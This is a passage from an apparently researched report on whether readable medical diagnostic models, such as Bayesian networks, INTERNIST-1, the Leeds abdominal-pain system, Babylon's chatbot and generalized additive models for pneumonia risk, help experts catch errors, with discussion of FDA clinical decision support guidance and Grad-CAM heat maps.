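| The participant became more confident | 19 | 31 |
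| The participant rated ALARM's model as too simple | 14 | 24 |

The first two results, though they look encouraging, come only from cases that ALARM got right. Suermondt and Cooper chose these cases deliberately to avoid misleading the participants. Anyone who moved closer to ALARM's output therefore also moved closer to the correct answer. If ALARM had been wrong, the same explanations might have made people more confident in a mistake. The researchers recognised this and left the question for later research.

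The third result is the closest the study comes to fault-finding. ALARM was identical in both conditions, but participants seem to have learned from the explanations how many possibilities it left out. A difference this large would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time, and the true probability may be higher because the same 13 people supplied all the readings.

Later studies have mostly asked people how well they thought they understood. Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, showed 20 people four kinds of explanation for a network about a murder case. Thirteen could not reach a conclusion from one, a table with three levels of detail. The most successful explanation compared possible scenarios for the crime. Twelve people drew a conclusion from it without any doubts, but it had an advantage because its inventors had designed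 the network to demonstrate it. Eleven people said the network itself gave them the most insight, more than chose any one explanation, although 17 of the 20 did not claim even basic knowledge of Bayesian networks.

That counts slightly in favour of the diagram, but a person can misread the network and still feel sure of a conclusion. The researchers note that they measured perceived rather than actual understanding. *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), published in a medical journal, also compared four kinds of explanation by how well people thought they understood them.

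A more promising idea is to let reviewers test their own claims against the network. Butz (2024), in *Enhancing Medical Decision Making with Bayesian Networks*, describes a method in which a doctor makes a claim, such as that a patient with high blood sugar has diabetes, and a program assembles arguments for and against it from the network. Each step in an argument has a strength, based on how much more likely its conclusion is than the next best alternative, and the program multiplies these strengths together. Butz warns that the product does not obey the usual rules of probability. A doctor who rejects an argument might therefore have found a flaw in the explanation rather than in the network.

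Recent work has concentrated on putting explanations into plain language. The method in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) describes in words each route by which the evidence affects the answer. Users rated its explanations 4.1 on average for understandability, compared with 3.24 and 3.15 for two alternatives. The paper leaves tests with doctors, and with networks of realistic size, for future research.

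Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, then tried the method on 124 members of the public and analysed the answers of the 88 who took enough time and did well on a short quiz. The participants saw a network about car insurance. In one scenario, the driver's car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the medical bills came to about 10,000 dollars. The network raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 13 to 55 per cent. Participants saw this prediction first alone and then with an explanation.

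Most participants said that the explanation increased their trust. The study had no comparison group, and everyone saw the explanation second, so some of the effect may have come from spending longer with the example. More importantly for a reviewer, the researchers had not put any mistakes into the network, so they could not tell whether the explanation would increase trust just as much when the network was wrong, which would be a drawback.

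Some participants nevertheless questioned the network itself. They asked where its starting probabilities came from, and why "no damage" initially had the highest probability when at least minor damage seemed almost inevitable to them. A good reviewer would ask the same questions, and these participants thought of them within about half an hour of being introduced to Bayesian networks.

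## How errors came to light in diagnostic systems in use

People found most of the errors described so far while building a model or running a study to look for errors. Once doctors or patients start using a system, many more people can notice its mistakes, but few of them see its diagram or tables.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds and beyond

The Leeds system for acute abdominal pain had one of the earliest thorough tests. During 1971 its builders entered the findings that a registrar (a surgeon still in training) had recorded for each of 304 patients. They kept the program's answers from the surgical team and waited for the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation. The program was right in 279 cases (91.8 per cent), while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6 per cent).

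Eight of the program's 25 failures involved patients whose condition was not on its list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. In two more cases, the doctors could not agree on what to enter. The remaining 15 were wrong choices among the seven conditions on the list. Anyone who read the list could have predicted the first eight failures, and the builders knew about this limit. The 15 wrong choices were discovered when the final diagnoses arrived.

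*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a later trial of the system in eight hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. After the system was introduced, the accuracy of the first doctor to see each patient rose from 45.6 to 65.3 per cent, and the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had already burst fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent.

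Four of the hospitals gave some doctors only the paper form for recording findings, and accuracy with the form alone rose from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent. With both the form and the computer, it reached 64.8 per cent. More than half of the improvement therefore came with the form, probably because it reminded doctors what to ask. If doctors become more accurate after an explicit model is introduced, that is only weak evidence that the model's contents are right, and it does not show that anyone has checked them.

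The program was right in 68.2 per cent of the 5,739 cases for which the trial could compare its answer with the final diagnosis, far below the 91.8 per cent in Leeds. Doctors often skipped the computer when a diagnosis seemed obvious, but adding those cases raised the figure only to just over 70 per cent. Adams and colleagues point out that the Leeds test had used registrars, while their trial relied on more junior doctors. If the junior doctors' findings were less reliable, a reviewer could have studied the tables closely without discovering why the program did worse.

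### Tracing the faults in INTERNIST-1

INTERNIST-1, the predecessor of QMR, provides better evidence about what an explicit model adds, because its builders traced its mistakes to their causes. Jack Myers, a celebrated diagnostician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began the project at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. By 1982 it had profiles of more than 500 diseases. Each finding in a profile has two ratings. Its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly it suggests the disease, and its frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have it. The program adds up points instead of calculating probabilities, so it is not a Bayesian network, but a doctor can read every entry.

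In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They had reviewed 42 cases and rejected the other 23 because the program lacked at least one major diagnosis in each. The 19 cases had 43 major diagnoses in total.

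| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital doctors | Experts who discussed the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed diagnoses | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program's most serious fault, which occurred six times, was to attribute a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure, and a low level of potassium in the blood. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, so it appeared in the disease's profile. But the profiles did not separate a disease's causes from its effects. Once the program had diagnosed encephalopathy, it treated the low potassium as explained and did not look for the real cause. A doctor who read the profile would probably have approved the entry, since the two do occur together. As with MYCIN's rules, the text was readable but did not explain why the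 entry was there.

A second fault was double counting. When bilirubin, a yellow pigment, builds up in the blood in a form that dissolves in water, it usually appears in the urine too. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis gives each of these findings an evoking strength of 2, which is worth 10 points, so a patient with both gets 20 points for what is nearly a single fact. Miller and colleagues proposed adding an intermediate variable for abnormal bilirubin metabolism that would cause both findings and count once.

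In each instance the builders learned that something was wrong by trying a case, then worked out what it was from the explicit entries in the profiles. They knew the program better than any outside reviewer could, so a reviewer might have taken much longer to trace the same errors.

### The cost of keeping a model correct

The team sometimes knew the cause of a fault but lacked the labor to repair it. Pople designed a successor that could represent intermediate states, the severity of an illness and its course over time, but it needed far more detailed profiles. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (Miller, 2010), Randolph Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, recalls Myers saying that he had already spent ten years' work on the existing profiles and did not have another "person-century" left for the new ones. Miller and Myers instead developed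 QMR, which kept the profiles in their old form.

The team looked for errors in the profiles by reading them and by running cases. Myers led a seminar on each new profile, in which the group compared it with profiles of similar diseases. Miller gives the example of noticing that the profile for widespread tuberculosis includes findings in the urinary and genital organs, while the one for a widespread yeast infection does not. Someone would then go to the library to find out whether this was a real difference or an omission. An explicit model makes this check easy, and the check can expose a missing entry without a patient's case.

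Myers then ran a textbook case of the disease, followed by harder published cases. Whenever the program got a confirmed diagnosis wrong, he carried out what Miller calls an "autopsy on the system". He changed an entry only if the medical literature supported the change, which kept him from adjusting the profiles just to pass the tests. The team saved about 2,000 cases over two decades and reran the textbook ones every two or three years to check whether later changes had introduced errors in cases the program had previously diagnosed correctly. Miller does not count how many errors the seminars and the cases each caught, so this experience supports doing both but does not show which is better.

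A new profile took two to four weeks of full-time reading, and the whole project took about 50 person-years. Miller estimates that 1 to 3 per cent of the known findings for a typical disease change each year. For 500 profiles of 85 findings each, that is 425 to 1,275 entries a year. A readable model that nobody maintains will therefore become wrong, even if every entry was right at first.

By the early 1990s several companies were selling diagnostic programs. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel on 105 difficult cases from real patients, summarized by ten experts. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 per cent, and on average the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had listed as reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses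 per case that the experts had not thought of but considered relevant. A reviewer who used only the experts' original lists would have counted these as mistakes.

Readers can use these scores to rank the programs, but not to find out why a program failed. It may have missed a disease because the profile was absent, a number was wrong, or its vocabulary had no term for an important finding. Finding the cause would require tracing each case, as Miller, Pople and Myers did.

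### Few users, few reports of errors

Few of these systems had many users. Reviews of Bayesian networks in health care have likewise found many published models but very few in clinical use. People who worked on or have studied the older systems give several reasons for this.

The best-supported explanation for doctors not using diagnostic systems is the time they took. Hasman reports that the desktop version of the Leeds program took a doctor five minutes per patient, which was too long for someone seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. Of the 76 doctors who answered a survey after the eight-hospital trial, 30 per cent said the program was time-consuming when they were busy. Yet 94 per cent thought it should be more widely available, so doctors' approval did not reliably predict whether they would use it.

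Another reason is that doctors seldom feel they need help. Hasman describes a study of a program for treating fractures, in which junior doctors were more than 90 per cent confident in their diagnoses but right less than 60 per cent of the time, though the study covered only one kind of injury. Miller suspects that sales of QMR faltered because the company that bought it did not train users well enough. He had seen capable doctors fail to use it productively after an hour's lecture.

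Jones and Jones (2022), in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, attribute the low use of diagnostic systems to models that are less accurate than users want. They argue that ordinary diagnostic networks count overlapping findings twice and handle related diseases badly. Both problems are real, but Jones and Jones were promoting their own program as the solution. Poor accuracy also can't fully explain low use, because the Leeds program outperformed senior surgeons and still wasn't widely adopted.

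Nobody in these accounts says that doctors rejected a program because they could not read its contents. Low use still makes mistakes harder to find, because fewer people might notice them, so a lack of complaints about a little-used program is weak evidence that it works correctly.

### Babylon's chatbot

Babylon Health, a London company, offered patients a symptom checker based on a large probabilistic model that medical experts had helped build. Patients described their symptoms to a chatbot and answered its questions. It then listed possible causes and gave advice, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. NHS patients could use the symptom checker from 2017 through the company's online GP service, and Babylon said that people had used it millions of times.

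David Watkins, a cancer specialist at the Royal Marsden hospital, began testing Babylon's chatbot in 2017 and posted videos of the results on Twitter under a pseudonym. He revealed his identity in February 2020 at a debate at the Royal Society of Medicine. According to the BMJ's *Row over Babylon's chatbot shows lack of regulation* (2020), he showed a test in which he posed as a 67-year-old man who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had pain in the centre of his chest while resting. The chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, and did not warn him that the cause might be his heart. MedCity News reported that it also suggested a sickle cell crisis, a complication of an inherited blood disease.

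Babylon responded with a press release that called Watkins a "troll". It said he had run about 2,400 tests and raised fewer than 100 results he found concerning. The company accepted that 20 of these were genuine errors, which is less than 1 per cent of the tests but at least a fifth of the results he raised. Watkins chose the cases himself, so neither figure estimates how often patients received bad advice. An error he triggered once could also recur for every patient who gave the same answers.

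Watkins had been raising his concerns since 2017 with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, and the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices. In early 2020 the BMJ reported that neither had taken regulatory action. The chatbot was registered with the MHRA as a class I device, the low-risk category. New rules due that May would have moved many such apps into a higher class.

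In December 2020 two senior MHRA officials wrote to Watkins that his concerns were "all valid and ones that we share". Lintern (2021), in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*, adds that the letter described some of the issues as outside the agency's remit, and that the stronger rules would no longer take effect as planned. The officials said confidentiality prevented them from discussing any particular investigation. The agency later refused a request for doctors' correspondence about Babylon, explaining in *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (MHRA, 2021) that it could not share information specific to a named manufacturer. Babylon pointed out that the MHRA had neither commented publicly on the safety of its product nor imposed a penalty.

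Watkins found these errors by entering cases, which did not require seeing the model. He could have tested a neural network the same way. Only Babylon's staff could benefit from the model's readability. They may have caught many other errors by reading it, before those errors reached patients, but outsiders could not know. The public reports also do not establish whether the chest-pain error came from a wrong probability, a missing arrow, the chatbot's choice of questions or the rules that turned probabilities into advice.

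The company's own tests had looked much better. Jones and Jones quote figures from a Babylon study in which the system included the right diagnosis among its first three for 96.7 per cent of 30 vignettes, compared with 90.3 per cent for doctors. Management in Practice, a magazine for GP practices, reported a letter in which three academics said that an earlier Babylon study did not offer convincing evidence that the system could perform better than doctors. Thirty vignettes are too few to rule out dangerous gaps. If a fault affects one patient in 50, a random set of 30 patients has a 55 per cent chance of including nobody affected by it.

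### The same network with a different question

Babylon researchers Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) showed in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* that a program's answers can change considerably while its network stays the same. They compared different ways of using one model of hundreds of diseases. The ordinary method ranks diseases by their posterior probability. They proposed ranking each disease instead by how many of the patient's symptoms would be expected to disappear if a doctor cured only that disease. A related measure is the number of symptoms that would remain if every other cause were absent.

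An invented example shows why the ranking can change. Suppose that 40 per cent of elderly smokers have emphysema, which does not cause chest pain in this network. Angina, which causes chest pain with strength 0.5, affects 5 per cent of smokers both with and without emphysema. The leak is 0.05. Of 100,000 such smokers, 7,375 have chest pain. Among these, 40 per cent have emphysema and 36 per cent have angina, so the ordinary method ranks emphysema first. But curing emphysema would not relieve anyone's chest pain, while curing angina would relieve it in 2,375 of the 7,375 patients, or 32 per cent. The new method therefore ranks angina first, as a doctor would.

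On 1,671 vignettes, the ordinary method was right 72.52 per cent of the time and the new method 77.26 per cent, compared with an average of 71.40 per cent for 44 doctors. The new method placed the correct disease higher than the ordinary method did in 412 vignettes and lower in 31, according to the corrected figures in the *Author Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021). The improvement was larger for rare diseases. The *Author Correction* also disclosed that all three authors worked for Babylon.

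Both versions have the same variables, arrows and numbers, so a reviewer who approved all of these would have approved both versions. The gain of almost five percentage points came from the question the researchers used the network to answer, and an expert who reviewed only the diagram and tables would miss an error in that question. The direction of the arrows also becomes important, because the new question is about what a cure would change.

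### Accuracy and the errors that remain

DXplain, one of the four programs in the 1994 comparison, is still in use. In 2025 Mitchell Feldman and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital, where DXplain originated, compared it with ChatGPT and Gemini on 36 patient cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72 per cent of cases, ChatGPT in 64 per cent and Gemini in 58 per cent. The gap between DXplain and ChatGPT is only three patients, and much stronger language models have appeared since, so the result doesn't reliably show which approach is more accurate now.

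Even if the accuracy gap between DXplain and a language model were large, it would not settle which is easier to review. When DXplain misses a disease, its builders can look up its entry for that disease and see whether a finding is missing, whereas a language model has no such entry. DXplain's advantage applies only once someone knows about the miss, and an accuracy score does not measure it.

Higher accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to find. If a program is wrong in 28 per cent of cases, a doctor who tries cases at random will encounter an error after about four cases on average. If it is wrong in 5 per cent, the doctor will need about 20. Reading a model does not take longer when errors are rarer, so it could be more useful for an accurate system, provided that readers can see the kind of errors it makes.

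Tests on real patients can reveal problems that tests on written cases miss. For *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department*, Knitza, Hasanaj and colleagues (2024) had 437 emergency patients use both programs, then asked doctors to compare the suggestions with the diagnosis at discharge. Ada had been 71 per cent accurate on written cases in a study by its manufacturer. In the emergency department, its first suggestion matched the discharge diagnosis in 14 per cent of patients and was at least plausible in 58 per cent. The doctors judged that Ada had failed to suggest a potentially life-threatening diagnosis in 13 per cent of patients, and Symptoma in 14 per cent.

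The patients could not have recognised these errors from the probabilities on the screen. Symptoma gave its first suggestion an average probability of 75 per cent when it matched the discharge diagnosis and 79 per cent when it was wrong.

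## Whether readable learned models helped people catch mistakes

Most of the models described so far were both readable and written by hand, which makes it hard to tell which property helped reviewers. But a model can be readable without being written by hand. The probabilities in the Leeds system came from patient records, and a doctor could read every one. Learned models can also be readable if their builders restrict their form. These models are a useful test of whether readability itself helps reviewers, because nobody chose their contents and no expert has a stake in defending them.

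### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a study from the mid-1990s. Researchers from several American institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, a neural network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. The score is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

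The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. A doctor would expect the opposite, but the rule was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

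Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, 20 per cent would die at home, and 11 per cent of other patients die. A model trained on hospital records will learn the 5 per cent figure and classify asthmatic patients as safe to send home. The model predicts what happens to patients who receive the usual care, but the hospital needs to know what would happen without that care.

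The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the network without the asthma input, but they chose to use logistic regression on patients because they could not tell what else the neural network had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive treatment, and a network could wrongly learn that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

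This is better evidence for readability than most of the other evidence from medicine. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, because asthmatic patients in the test would also have survived more often. Someone had to see the rule and know that it made no medical sense. Caruana and colleagues do not say who did, or whether that person was reviewing the rules systematically.

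A reviewer could also have found the error without looking inside a model. Running the same patient through the neural network with and without asthma would probably have shown the predicted risk falling. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed has only 46 inputs, so changing each in turn would not take long. But a neural network can combine inputs in any way, and asthma might lower the predicted risk only in patients with certain other findings. Unlike someone who has read a complete list of rules, a reviewer who tests a network never knows how many odd combinations remain.

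### One curve for each input

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a generalized additive model. This kind of model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up their values:

risk score = baseline + curve for age + curve for temperature + curve for asthma + …

The total score is the logarithm of the odds of death, which the model converts to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−score). A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10 per cent risk. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. An 86-year-old with that fever, whose other features contribute zero, has a score of −0.85 and a 30 per cent risk of death. For someone under 50 with the same fever, age subtracts about 0.25 instead, and the risk is 19 per cent.

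Logistic regression is a special case in which every curve is a straight line. Freely shaped curves let the model learn that both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous. Caruana and colleagues also allowed ten terms that each depend on two inputs together, such as age and cancer, and displayed these as coloured maps. The complete model had 56 terms.

They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees and are hard to read. According to AAAS's summary of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the model was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project. On these data, at least, the researchers did not have to give up accuracy for a readable model.

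The asthma pattern reappeared, this time as a graph showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain looked suspicious for the same reason. Both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because patients with these conditions received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody had recognised these two problems in the 1990s, although the project used readable models then too. Either those models did not contain the patterns or people overlooked them. Caruana and colleagues had not yet confirmed that the two terms were errors, and recommended further investigation.

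The curves also exposed a misunderstanding of what the data meant. The heart rate graph oddly showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers investigated and found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. For 91 per cent of patients the recorded value was zero, which meant that the heart rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. A hand-specified model would probably not have revealed this, because an expert would have supplied figures for real heart rates without looking at the hospital's records.

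Other features of the curves were harder to judge. The risk of death jumped at age 67 and again at 86. The researchers suggested that the first jump might reflect changes in people's activity or health insurance after retirement, and that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or might be an accident of the data. People can think of a plausible explanation for almost any jump in a curve, so an expert's finding a curve reasonable is weak evidence that it is right.

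### What an expert can repair

The asthma term is easy to remove. The model's builders adjust every curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction. An expert can also redraw the curve. Suppose asthma subtracts 0.5 from the score, which lowers a 10 per cent risk to about 6 per cent. Deleting the term restores the 10 per cent, and changing it to +0.5 gives about 15 per cent.

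The expert knows the first figure is wrong but can't use the data to find the right one, because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. A test on past patients would even make the repaired model look worse than the original. The expert therefore has to set the new number by hand, so it has the same weaknesses as the estimates experts gave for Bayesian networks.

Deleting one curve may also leave part of the error in the model. The pneumonia data include wheezing, which is common in people with asthma. If training assigned some of the benefit of intensive care to wheezing, an asthmatic patient who wheezes will still get a risk score that is too low. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations, and that adding or removing an input and retraining the model would change some of the other curves.

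Caruana (2017) argued in a lecture that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it. In 2022 Zijie Wang and colleagues presented GAM Changer, a program in which people can reshape a model's curves on screen. They reported that physicians had started using it to investigate and fix models of pneumonia and sepsis. Their formal evaluation, however, involved seven data scientists and mainly examined whether the program was easy to use and suited their work. It did not measure whether edits by doctors made predictions safer.

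A model's size also limits this kind of review. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, so a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 74 hours. For each of three patients, the researchers showed only the six terms that added most to that patient's risk.

Such a short list helps a doctor understand why a patient's predicted risk is high, but it would hide an error like the one about asthma. The list puts the terms that raise the predicted risk most at the top, and asthma would appear near the bottom because it wrongly lowered the prediction. A doctor would also need to see the terms that lower the predicted risk most.

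### When people see the weights while making decisions

Reading a model to find faults is a different task from using it to make a decision. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied the second task in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Some saw the model's weights, for example that each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. Others saw only its predictions. The researchers assigned people at random, and everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

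In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight facts about an apartment. As the researchers expected, people who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included apartments that the model overpriced, such as an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model either ignored the number of bedrooms or didn't relate it to the number of bathrooms, so the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the price. A participant who noticed the strange layout should have given a much lower figure. The table shows how seeing the weights affected people's corrections for such apartments.

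| Participants | What they did | Effect of seeing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Guessed the model's prediction, saw it, then estimated the price | Smaller corrections |
| 750 | The same, with prices closer to the US average | Smaller corrections |
| 1,000 | Estimated all the prices before seeing the model, then revised them | No significant difference |
| 800 | Saw the prediction, then estimated the price; about half also got a warning about the unusual layout | Smaller corrections without the warning; no significant difference with it |

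In the first experiment, a difference as large as the one for the three-bathroom apartment would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. The result was less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction, though their estimates were further from the actual sale price. Participants with no model did better on this apartment than those with one, whether or not the latter could see the weights.

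Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who were busy with the weights overlooked the apartment's strange layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the layout. The third is also consistent with it, since participants had to think about each apartment before any model could distract them. But even with the warning, people who could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom were not measurably better at correcting its price for the odd apartment than people who could not see the weights.

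These experiments are much larger than the study of the ALARM network, but they are less relevant to medicine in some respects. The participants were members of the public paid between $1.00 and $2.50, whereas an expert might know at once that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. The three-bathroom apartments did not exist, so the researchers could not compare anyone's estimate with a true price. All four experiments used a single model of a single neighbourhood.

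### Looking for faults and getting work done

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues realised from the large weight on bathrooms that the model would overprice an apartment with too many of them, and they designed their test cases accordingly. They concede that this would have been harder with a model they could not read. But showing participants the same weights made them worse at correcting the model's overpricing.

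The researchers were looking for a weakness, had time to think about it and could choose the apartment that would expose it. The participants were estimating a series of prices, and nobody had asked them to criticise the model. The people who recognised the asthma rule were in a position much closer to the researchers', because they were deciding whether any of the models was safe to use.

The two errors also differ in how easy they are to see. A doctor can spot the asthma rule just by reading it, because it contradicts medical knowledge. A weight of $350,000 for a bathroom may look reasonable, since larger apartments usually have more bathrooms. It becomes a mistake only when the reader applies it to an unusual apartment, much as the invented pig network went wrong only for pigs with malaise. Reading a curve or weight on its own seems to work best when it is wrong in every case.

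People looking for faults in a model can still miss them if they misunderstand what they are looking at. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more to learn how well two tools helped them uncover common problems with data and models. One tool displayed the curves of generalized additive models, and the other estimated how much each input contributed to a prediction. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and used them wrongly, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed, even though finding such problems is part of their work. However, they knew the software better than the subject of the data, so the study is weaker evidence about how a lung specialist would interpret a curve for asthma.

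The results are compatible, but no experiment has tested the possible reasons for their differences separately. The people who found the asthma error differed from the apartment participants in their knowledge, their task and probably the time they had. A direct test would give doctors a readable model with known faults, ask some to review it and others to use it on patients, and vary how much of the model each group could see. The evidence so far better supports having specialists examine a readable model before a hospital adopts it than displaying its contents to every doctor who uses it.

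### The American rule on independent review

US law relies partly on review by the doctor who is using the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many diagnostic programs, but a law of December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exemption. The text, which the consultancy Innolitics has transcribed, lists four conditions that a program must meet:

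1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional. A symptom checker for patients, such as Babylon's, would not qualify.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and not to rely primarily on them.

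The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

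For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language what information the program uses, how they developed it, which patients' data they relied on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The program should also give the doctor relevant details about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. The guidance is not binding, and makers may use other approaches that also let a doctor review the basis of the advice. It does not require a model that a doctor can read in full, and it lists machine learning among the methods a maker might summarise, so a neural network could apparently qualify if its maker supplied enough of this information.

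In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth condition because doctors do not learn enough about what information it uses, how its maker separated the training data from the test data, or which variables most influenced its recommendation.

Most of the recommended information would not have exposed the asthma error. A maker could truthfully have listed asthma among the inputs, described the thousands of patients in the data and reported high accuracy. The list of influential variables would have offered the best chance of catching the mistake, if it included variables that lowered the predicted risk. A doctor treating an asthmatic patient would then have had to notice the entry and realise why it was wrong.

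The legal test concerns what the maker intends the software to allow, so no experiment could prove it false. But it would offer patients little protection if doctors who can review the basis of a recommendation seldom notice when the recommendation is bad. The apartment experiments give some reason to worry about this, because people who saw more of the basis for a bad prediction corrected it less. The experiments don't show that doctors would behave the same way.

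The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion. In its view, programs for urgent decisions don't meet the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review them. It also advises makers to present the most relevant information first to avoid information overload, which is consistent with what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found.

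Its advice to point out unexpected values resembles the warning in their fourth experiment, but might not have the same effect. A program that checked each value separately would give no warning about one bedroom and three bathrooms, because only the combination is strange.

The guidance calls for little evidence that doctors can use the information, stating only that makers may need to test usability "in some cases". A more informative test would include recommendations that the makers know are wrong, and measure how many of them doctors reject with and without the explanation. It would also need realistic time limits, since busy doctors found even the Leeds program too slow.

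The question of who should do the checking came up again in August 2026, when FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors argued that technology companies should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Their argument concerns devices that the FDA regulates, but it is at least as strong for exempt software, which the FDA does not review as a device before doctors use it.

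## What experts can find in neural networks

The pneumonia models had inputs with medical names, such as asthma and temperature, so a doctor could see how each one affected the predicted risk. A neural network that reads X-rays takes pixels as input, which have no medical meaning on their own. Before an expert can review such a network, somebody has to translate part of what it does into terms the expert recognises.

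### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. Grad-CAM is the most common way of making one, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies involving clinicians. Grad-CAM uses a late stage of the network, where the image has become a coarse grid. Each square holds one number for each visual pattern the network has learned to detect. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a disease would rise if a pattern were slightly stronger, and uses the result as that pattern's weight. It then adds up the weighted numbers in each square and replaces negative totals with zero.

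Suppose there are two patterns, with weights of 0.6 and −0.2. A square where their strengths are 5 and 1 gets 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8 and appears bright. A square where their strengths are 1 and 4 gets 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.2, which becomes zero, so it stays dark.

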